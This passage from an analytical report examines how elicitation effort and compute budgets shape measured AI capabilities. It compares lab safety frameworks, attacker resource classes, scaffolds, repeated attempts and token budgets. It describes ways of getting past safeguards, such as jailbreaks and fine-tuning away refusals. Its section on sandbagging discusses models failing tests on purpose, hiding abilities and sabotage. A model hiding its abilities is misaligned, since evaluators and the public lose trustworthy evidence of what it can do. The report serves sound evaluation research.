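An evaluator who only matches the attacker's effort has almost no guarantee that the attacker will fail. To limit the attacker's chance of success to 5%, he needs 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, and that limit applies to only one method. He can learn more by looking at how the attempts failed, because a model that never gets past the first of ten steps is probably further from success than one that fails at the last.

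Evaluators rarely have 58 times an attacker's budget. They can partly make up for the shortfall with better access to the model, or add a safety margin by treating the model as somewhat more capable than their tests showed.

### What the rules require

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an early set of instructions called *Guidelines for capability elicitation*. METR asked evaluators to read failed attempts and separate real failures from spurious ones. A refusal or a badly formatted command is spurious because an attacker could probably fix it with modest effort. METR asked evaluators to fix or discount such failures, and to leave a margin for improvements that come after the test.

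Much of this is now in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, so they have accepted its requirements even where their own frameworks are vaguer.

The table compares the Code with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

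| Rules | Attacker assumed | Elicitation required | Safety margin | Safeguards during capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training for known weapons, a well-funded team for new ones | No set level | No set size | No rule |
| OpenAI | The adversary in each threat model, such as a novice seeking a known biological weapon | Best available scaffolds and strongest settings, plus further training if the weights will be public | No set size, but each test counts as a lower limit | Off, using a version that hardly ever refuses |
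| Google DeepMind | Depends on the threat, such as people with low to medium resources for biological weapons | Scaffolds and other additions that people are likely to build | Alert levels meant to trigger before the model reaches the threshold | Off |
| EU Code | Whoever might misuse the model in the scenario under study | State of the art, at least matching those people's abilities and the model's expected use | Required, and must allow for weak elicitation and later improvements | Outside evaluators get the version with the fewest |

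Under these rules, a company usually decides which attackers are relevant and how much effort they would make. ISO/IEC 17825 sets a number of traces, but none of the four texts sets a number of tokens, attempts or working hours. Two companies could follow the Code in good faith but put very different amounts of effort into the same test.

OpenAI's rule is the most specific about method. It tells evaluators to approximate the high end of what an adversary could extract from a model, given the access the adversary will have. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as saying that it regards any one-time elicitation as a lower limit on what a model can do. The article also describes two kinds of test: ones that take few resources and can be run often, and rigorous "Deep Dives" that OpenAI runs less often.

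These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was working on a new version of the framework. OpenAI still used the existing Critical threshold for its decision on Astra in September.

### Anthropic's move away from numbers

Anthropic once set fixed numbers for both effort and margin. The first version of its policy, from 2023, required evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer, so that they would warn of a dangerous capability well before further scaling produced it.

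After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own rules and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. In one area, the evaluations were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic's methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. It had finished one round of tests three days late to improve the elicitation, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that evaluators would have less reason to rush.

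In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements. Evaluators had to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic argued that specific methods go out of date and that the science was too immature to set a precise buffer. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still didn't specify the size of the margin. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model with the weaker safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, the policy required the stronger safeguards and a follow-up assessment.

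The main text of the current version, 3.4, has no rule on elicitation. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but says it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It must instead publish a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence and reasoning.

There are good reasons to give up the old numbers. An attacker's effort has no fixed relation to the amount of compute a company uses, and 1% of that compute could be far more than an amateur would use or far less than a state would. But an outsider could have checked whether Anthropic had used 1%, and can check whether it matched an attacker's expected effort only if Anthropic says what effort it expected.

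### How skilled the attacker is

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons applies to attackers with basic technical training, such as a science degree. Its threshold for new weapons applies to a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses this second threshold if it can replace the help of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds.

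This second attacker has changed over time. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for helping "moderately resourced state programs". Its February *Risk Report* (2026) described moderately resourced attackers, including teams backed by experts, and Anthropic revised the threshold again in May. A result for one of these attackers doesn't automatically apply to the next. In the February report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help an already well-resourced group with new weapons, and could not give novices enough help to develop them. These claims are separate because a novice might benefit from instructions that an expert already knows, and an expert might benefit from an answer that a novice couldn't use.

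Giving the evaluator as much skill as possible therefore isn't always cautious. If a biologist completes a dangerous task with a model's help, she may have done the difficult parts herself, so the result doesn't show that a novice could do it. But if she finds a prompt or builds a scaffold that gets the model to do the difficult parts, a novice can copy it. Smart card evaluations similarly separate the effort of the identification phase from that of the exploitation phase. Evaluators could have experts develop the method and novices carry it out, and report the effort of each.

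For some threats, the attacker is the model itself. Anthropic's policy also covers models that might sabotage the organisations using them. Such a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which evaluators call sandbagging, and a larger budget would not necessarily reveal what it can do. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging among the areas that need more research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives as one limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and might recognise tests more often than it believes.

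Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is closer to a minimum-effort measure. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. A model that could do all the work at 20 times the cost would not meet this condition, though it would be close if prices were falling quickly. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely.

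### How much a "motivated" attacker spends

Shah and colleagues say that evaluators should make an effort comparable to a motivated bad actor's, but don't specify how much effort that is. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, gives budgets that could make this more concrete. It divides attackers who might steal a model into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC).

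| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal group or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

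An evaluator who gives a model 40 attempts at a task, with five million tokens each, would spend $2,000 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens. That is twice the entire budget of an OC1 attacker, a fifth of an OC2 attacker's, and 0.2% of an OC3 attacker's. If the model fails, the evaluator has some evidence about what amateurs could do with it, but very little about what criminal groups could do. The evaluator may also have spent months building the scaffold, while an amateur has only several days, so the evaluator should compare working time as well as money.

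RAND's classes describe skill in breaking into computers, so they fit evaluations of cyberattacks best. They don't measure scientific training, and a criminal group with a million dollars may not have a biologist. The attacker team that Anthropic tells evaluators to assume for new weapons has a budget somewhere around OC3 or OC4, but it is dangerous because of its scientific training.

RAND's attacker classes also help evaluators decide what access each attacker should have. RAND pairs each class with a security level, and a company at level SL4 should be able to stop attackers up to OC4 from stealing its models. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for models that could help with new weapons. If a company has achieved this, a criminal group has to use the model through the company's products, with their filters and account bans. Only the most capable states could steal the weights and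 train away the refusals. An evaluator who overestimates the company's security would therefore give the criminal group too little access in tests.

### Testing the safeguards separately

Capability tests with safeguards off show what someone could do if the safeguards failed completely. Evaluators need a second test, with the safeguards on, to find out how much effort it takes to get past them. This is a minimum-effort evaluation, and the resource is the effort needed to find a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to answer requests it should refuse.

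Since a real attacker may work much harder than the testers, Shah and colleagues give the testers extra advantages. The testers might know exactly how the safeguards work, or attack a version with looser filters. This resembles the backwards evaluation of chips, and it is similarly difficult to calculate what each advantage is worth. Shah and colleagues also recommend that the testers work separately from the people who built the safeguards, so that both groups are less likely to overlook the same weakness. They say that such tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to the overall risk.

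The attacker assumed in this test can also differ from the one in the capability test. Anthropic says the safeguards in its ASL-3 deployment standard are aimed mainly at people with relatively modest resources and expertise who want chemical or biological weapons. It tests these safeguards partly with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic says it may in future have to stop more sophisticated attackers than these methods can simulate, including states with large teams.

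In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding at least as much through internal search as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. It declared the goal completed in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons filters between April and September. The comparison is a useful minimum standard, because a company that finds less than its bounty hunters clearly isn't trying hard enough. But finding more than they did doesn't show that the company would find as much as a state.

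### What published results reveal about the attacker

To tell which attacker an evaluator simulated, a reader needs to know who the attacker was, what access the attacker had, and how much effort went into the test. Published results include the first of these most often. The February Risk Report, for example, says that the threat from known weapons comes from "individuals or small groups with limited resources", but it doesn't give the number of attempts or tokens those resources would allow.

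OpenAI's description of the Critical threshold says that Astra can exploit well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". That is enough to establish that Astra has the capability, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether to worry about amateurs or only about states, because that depends on what the tools are and what each successful attack costs. The number of Linux exploits has the same limitation. If 948 exploits took $1 million of computation, each cost about $1,000, which an amateur could afford. At $100 million, each would have cost about $100,000, which is more than even a professional on an OC2 budget could pay.

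Missing details about methods matter more when a company concludes that a model lacks a capability. Some of Anthropic's evaluations left out basic techniques, including step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic recorded these gaps in an internal report and later disclosed them publicly, but a reader who had seen only the results could not have known that step-by-step reasoning was missing.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review only if a report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. The outside reviewers see nearly everything and publish their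 comments. For other reports, at least 200 employees see the full version and can object if they think the evaluators assumed too weak an attacker.

Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how evaluators got a model to help with a weapon could show attackers how to do the same. But a company could withhold the prompts and still publish the number of attempts, tokens used, cost and hours of expert work, along with whether the safeguards were on. Readers could then compare the test with an attacker's resources, much as smart card buyers could if they saw the points for each factor as well as the final rating.

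## How elicitation effort changes measured capability

An evaluator can raise a model's score without changing the test. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly in order of cost, and the attackers who could copy each one.

| Method | What the evaluator changes | Who could copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The wording of the task | Anyone who can use the model |
| Tools | What the model can operate, such as a web browser or a command line | Anyone who can install agent software |
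| Scaffold | How the model plans, acts and checks its work | Anyone, if the scaffold is public; otherwise a programmer with a few weeks to spare |
| Repeated attempts | How often the model tries, and how the evaluator picks a result | Anyone who can pay for the attempts and recognise a success |
| Further training | The model's weights | Someone with the weights or a fine-tuning service, plus training data and computing power |

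The order is not strict, since hundreds of attempts at a hard task can cost more than a short training run.

### Prompts and tools

A model that refuses to answer questions can appear unable to answer them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. The standard version scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Other models in the comparison also refused, and the testers got around this with jailbreak prompts and repeated attempts, which require no training.

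Better prompts can also help a model that does try. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a program or file. After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt and rewrote the task description for the next one. The model solved more puzzles this way than when it was given the original prompt the same number of times. The method takes one extra call to the model per attempt and no expertise in cybersecurity, so an amateur could copy it.

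A tool helps only if it supplies something the model lacks. In the tests of gpt-oss, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. In cybersecurity, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. The testers also had to block every website that contained solutions to the test puzzles, because an attacker with a new target would have no published solution to look up.

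### Scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds with five models on the same tasks. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 53 easier tasks and 86 harder ones, and planned three attempts at each task for every combination of model and scaffold. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress. The third makes the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools.

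On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold.

| Model | Gap on easier tasks (percentage points) | Gap on harder tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
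| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones the most capable model had the largest gap.

The 28-point figure excludes runs interrupted by a software fault. The fault affected the two more structured scaffolds most. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus shrinks to 14 points. This is the more cautious figure, because some of the interrupted runs would probably have succeeded.

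The scaffolds also differed in their tools, with ReAct having a full web browser and the other two having web search and a text editor. Those two did about equally well with Opus, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tools on the gap from the effect of how the model worked. More structure can also lower scores. Haiku solved only 23% of the easier tasks with the scaffold that plans first, far fewer than with either of the others. Starace switched off every model's reasoning mode to save money, so even the best of these scores may understate what the models can do.

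An older example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) scored about 33% with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use that model reached 62.2%. The comparison was not controlled, and the best scaffolds often use more computation and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing test cases. Some of the gain would disappear on other tasks, but an attacker with one kind of target could also tailor a scaffold to it.

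Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that, in January 2026, scores with weak and strong elicitation would be 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles. They thought the gap was smaller on Cybench probably because people had put little work into scaffolds for it. A small gap between weak and strong elicitation can therefore mean that little effort has gone into developing stronger methods.

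Building a good scaffold takes time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in one study, and less on the others. RAND's professional attacker has several weeks and could match that effort, but the amateur has only several days and would have to wait for someone to publish a tuned scaffold.

### Repeated attempts

Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n recorded attempts at a task succeeded, they estimate it as

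pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of about 75%.

An attacker benefits from the higher figure only if he can recognise the attempt that worked. In cybersecurity this is usually easy, because he can see whether he got into the system. When he can't check an answer, he can take the most common one from many attempts, but this helps only if the right answer is already the most common. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include the right answer at least once 97% of the time, but the more attempts he makes, the more likely he is to pick the wrong answer. Wallace and colleagues found that taking the most common answer did not improve the score of gpt-oss on a multiple-choice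 biology test.

The attacker also has to be able to fail without being stopped. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets he can reset, such as a program on his own computer, from targets that retain the effects of his earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks after several wrong passwords. The bank card in the earlier example belongs to the second group.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach a pass@k of 75% on professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles. They extrapolated this number from a fitted curve, so it is only a rough guide. A well-funded group searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

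### Training on a small budget

Wei and colleagues also asked how an attacker should use eight hours of computing time, costing less than $36, on a single H100 AI chip. They assumed the attacker had no stronger model to learn from and no expert advice.

With one attempt per puzzle, the original agent solved 58% of the 36 test puzzles on average. Letting the model rewrite the prompt after each failure was the best use of the budget and raised the score by more than 40%, from about 21 puzzles to 29 or more. Part of this gain comes from allowing several attempts. The puzzles come from a competition for high school students, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended systems.

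The attacker can instead train the model on its own successes. The model produced 33 successful attempts at a separate set of 54 practice puzzles. Five passes of training on these attempts improved its results on the test puzzles, however many attempts it was allowed. Ten passes made its solutions less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

Wei and colleagues also had the model redesign its own scaffold, using its scores on the practice puzzles as a guide. The model found a better scaffold, though results varied widely between designs. Both kinds of preparation used much of the small budget, because the attacker has to collect practice tasks and test each new version. But an attacker who gets only one attempt at the target can do little except prepare.

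RAND's amateur attacker has up to $1,000, nearly 30 times the cost of this experiment. An evaluation that omits these steps may therefore underestimate even the weakest attacker, if he can get the weights and has the skill to use them.

### Training for the worst case

The attacker in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss is much richer. A company can no longer filter requests or withdraw a model once it has published the weights, so before release, Wallace and colleagues did what they thought a capable attacker would do afterwards. They assumed the attacker understood machine learning, could collect training data for the harmful task, and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Judged by budget alone, this attacker falls in RAND's class OC4, which includes routine operations by leading state agencies.

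The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers, using OpenAI's own training software. One stage of training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without harming the model's general abilities. They also trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, and compared both with o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights were not public.

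In biology, the trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on average across four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit. In cybersecurity, training made little difference. The score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

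OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help with known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the trained versions of gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released the model.

It is hard to tell how close these tests came to the worst case. OpenAI's training software is probably better than what most attackers have, but Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the model's maximum. Their training data were limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple scaffolds and did not restore the material on dangerous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI having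 judged o3 correctly.

They also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to see how much its release would add to what attackers already had. They gave only gpt-oss the extra training, which probably exaggerates its advantage and makes their finding of a small added risk more convincing. But they warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could still reach a dangerous level.

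Some researchers are trying to build models that resist harmful training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) assumes an attacker who has the weights and chooses the data, the training method and the number of training steps. The attacker succeeds only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general abilities. According to the paper's subtitle, defences against such training "erode under continued training". A defence that holds for 1,000 steps may fail after 2,000, so a test of a defence means little unless the evaluator reports how many steps the simulated attacker used.

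### How much elicitation published studies report

Academic studies are a poor guide to the upper end of what models can do. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The best model in each paper trailed the best one available at the time of testing by a median of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is about eight points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same index.

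The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers do not report. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers that reported a test date and tested a model with a known index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

In an analysis of the full text of 4,766 papers, only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools said whether it had access to any. Of those testing a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% said whether it was on. Only 1.18% of papers reported all the settings that applied. An omission does not prove that the researchers used a poor setting, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a weak test.

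Several small losses can add up to a large one. If nine settings each independently lower a model's score by 5%, the model keeps only 63% of its original score. Real settings interact, so Gringras and Salahshoor offer this kind of calculation as an illustration. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models the researchers had tested.

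### Models that underperform on purpose

All these methods assume that the model does its best once conditions are right. Sandbagging breaks that assumption.

In the earlier example of a positive control, a procedure succeeded with 95% of capable models, so a failure cut the odds that a new model was capable by a factor of 20. Suppose a capable model has a 10% chance of recognising the test and failing it on purpose. The chance that a capable model fails is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%, and a failure cuts the odds by a factor of about 7. Even if the procedure succeeded with every capable model that didn't fail on purpose, a failure would cut the odds by at most a factor of 10. More attempts cannot raise this limit if the model fails on purpose every time.

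Reading a model's failed attempts may not show whether it lacks an ability or is hiding it. Wallace and colleagues saw gpt-oss give up on promising approaches too soon and attributed this to weak general skills. They are probably right, but a model hiding its ability could behave the same way.

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models with a known hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden abilities without using the password. Training on a few good demonstrations often recovered them fully, and sometimes also recovered other abilities locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, often worked too.

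*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set two teams against each other. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and the other could not reliably identify which ones did. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden abilities, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that had hidden nothing, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for a capability evaluation, because an attacker with the same access could also train the model on one demonstration.

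These results are encouraging, but the researchers had installed the hiding behaviour by training, which may make it unusually easy to remove by further training. A model that decided for itself to hide an ability might be harder to unlock. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes shows, so there would be nothing to reward if the model never gave a good answer. Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, and there may be no such person for the abilities that worry evaluators most.

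How much sandbagging matters depends on the threat. If a model hides an ability from everyone, a criminal may have as much trouble using it as the evaluator had finding it, unless he can train the model. But if the threat is sabotage by the model itself, the model can use the ability whenever it chooses, so a low score on the evaluation gives no protection.

### When to stop

An evaluator can stop at the first convincing success. If there is none, he needs some other reason to stop.

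Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and the number of steps per attempt at least until the score levels off, and show that it has. This would improve many published evaluations, which fix both numbers in advance. But the score can level off with one method when another would still raise it. In their own experiment, each additional attempt with the original prompt helped less than the one before, while a rewritten prompt led to more solved puzzles with the same number of attempts. Similarly, voting did not raise gpt-oss's score on the multiple-choice biology test, although training and a web browser had improved its results on many biology tests.

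Scores that level off at about the same point across several different methods are more informative than a plateau from one method, especially if different people developed the methods. An evaluator can also bring in a new team that has not seen the earlier work and give it a fixed amount of time. If the new team quickly finds a large improvement, the first team stopped too soon. The new team should choose its methods on practice tasks and report the score on separate ones, because the highest score among many scaffolds on a single small test is partly due to luck.

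The evaluator can also run the full procedure on a locked model of similar ability. If the procedure fails to recover an ability the locked model is known to have, a low score for the new model means little, even if more effort has stopped raising that score. Success is weaker evidence than failure, for the reasons already given, but it rules out some simple mistakes.

Evaluators can also stop once their effort clearly exceeds the attacker's. This works best when the company serves the model itself, because the company can then retest as better methods appear and add safeguards if necessary. Once the weights are public, attackers can keep improving their methods for years.

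None of these rules gives an upper limit on what a model can do, and nobody can calculate one, though evaluators sometimes can for a chip. A score that stops rising therefore shows only that the methods tried so far have stopped helping. A useful report would list those methods and state how much the last one added, since an evaluation needs a larger safety margin if the score was still rising by ten points when the money ran out than if it had not risen for a month.

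## How the compute budget changes measured capability

Most evaluations of AI agents stop each attempt after a fixed number of tokens. An attempt that reaches this cap counts as a failure, just like a wrong answer. The score therefore doesn't distinguish tasks the model can't do from tasks it could have finished with more tokens.

A cap affects long tasks most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any AI agent had needed to solve it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and finds that the two quantities rise roughly in proportion. AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour's work at millions and a week's work at billions. (These round figures rise faster than AISI's own fitted curve, in which a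 task 60 times as long needs at most about 60 times as many tokens, so they only indicate the scale.)

An hour's work can take millions of tokens because the count includes everything the model reads, and an agent normally rereads its history at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the agent produces or receives 100,000 new tokens but processes about five million.

Token use correlates much more weakly with human time at the level of individual tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.32 between experts' difficulty ratings for coding tasks and the number of tokens agents used. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. The range of task lengths was narrower than AISI's, and the figures describe the tokens agents typically used, not the fewest needed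 to succeed.

### Success curves

Evaluators don't have to settle on a single cap. They can give every attempt a large budget, record when it first succeeds, and plot

S(t) = the share of attempts that succeeded within t tokens.

Suppose four of five attempts succeed, after 0.5, 2, 8 and 30 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The score is 20% with a cap of one million tokens, 60% with ten million and 80% with 50 million.

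This curve is a measured counterpart of p(r), the highest success probability of any attack with resources r. Apart from sampling error, it is a lower bound on p(r), because a better scaffold or prompt might succeed with fewer resources. The right-hand end of the curve is relevant to well-funded attackers, and the left-hand end shows what an amateur could do.

The curve can never fall, even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It can also mislead about small budgets if the model has access to its remaining budget and paces its work to fit. In a February note, METR (2026) suggests that an agent with too few tokens might "panic" and submit many of its solutions right at the end. METR used success curves to check whether its own budgets were large enough. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, had not clearly levelled off at eight million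 tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured success curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They ran three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five of the benchmarks, and reused AISI's earlier results for two sets of cybersecurity tasks. Each model attempted every task five times under each condition, with the same simple ReAct scaffold.

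The caps ranged from five million to 100 million tokens per attempt. Attempts could run that long because of context compaction, in which the model replaces the older parts of its history with a summary when the history gets too long. In the five main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. An attempt ended early if a second model judged that at least the last three answers were equivalent.

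The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and the cap in the five main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 86 command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
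| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering tasks | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains are hard to compare because the budget rose tenfold for FrontierMath but by less than 50% for TerminalBench. When AISI measured from a baseline of one million tokens, raising the budget to ten million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On those benchmarks, much of the benefit of extra tokens comes within budgets that evaluators already use. The FrontierMath figure is also imprecise because a single problem is worth more than eight points.

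The usual budgets are partly estimates. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of the 61 published sources they checked for these benchmarks did not state a token limit. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, they had to convert limits on time or the number of steps into tokens.

HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens doing little. The model responds to a medical conversation, and a second model grades the response against criteria written by doctors. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI says that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model giving medical advice had no such check, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the models also had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam and gained almost 12 points there. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the answers may depend mainly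 on the model's knowledge, that the grader may not detect further improvement, or that the scaffold may not suit the task.

All six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving at the cap. However, the threshold for "still improving" was low, requiring only that a model's score rise by at least one point for every tenfold increase in tokens.

With large budgets, newer models generally scored higher than older ones. They solved harder tasks and were more consistent, but token savings were less widespread. A low budget can therefore hide progress between generations. Average scores also hide regressions, as AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

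### Being told when an answer is right

McFadyen and colleagues tested two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the model learned after each submission only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct or, for HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

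This feedback can make a model look more capable than it is. A model can rule out each answer marked wrong and try another. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could find the answer by guessing each option in turn. Feedback can also keep a model working when it might otherwise have stopped with a wrong answer.

Removing the feedback eliminated only part of the inflation in scores. An attempt still counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, so the scoring used the answer key to pick the best one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer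 kept it.

Telling the model whether each attempt succeeded is realistic for attacks whose results are easy to check, such as breaking into a computer, provided that failed attempts don't alert the target's owner. For open-ended scientific questions, checking one answer might take weeks in a laboratory. An evaluation that tells the model which answers about a biological weapon are correct therefore simulates an attacker who already knows those answers and has little need for the model.

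A grader's mistakes can also lower the score. McFadyen and colleagues used two stronger models to check the model that graded answers to Humanity's Last Exam. The grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected 22 of 184 correct ones. Some models therefore received feedback that a correct answer was wrong, which probably made their scores slightly too low.

### One long attempt or many short ones

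An evaluator with ten million tokens can use them on one attempt or on ten attempts of one million each. If the model succeeded at a constant rate of λ per token, however long it had been working, the choice would make no difference. The chance of at least one success with a total budget of B tokens would be 1 − e^(−λB) either way.

Real attempts differ because a task may need a minimum amount of work and an attempt can get stuck. Suppose half of all attempts at a task succeed after 30 million tokens and the other half never do. With a budget of 100 million tokens, one long attempt has a 50% chance of success. Three attempts of 33 million tokens each have an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds, and ten attempts of 10 million each have no chance of success.

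McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten attempts that each used a tenth of it. The percentages in the table use the caps given earlier as the total budget.

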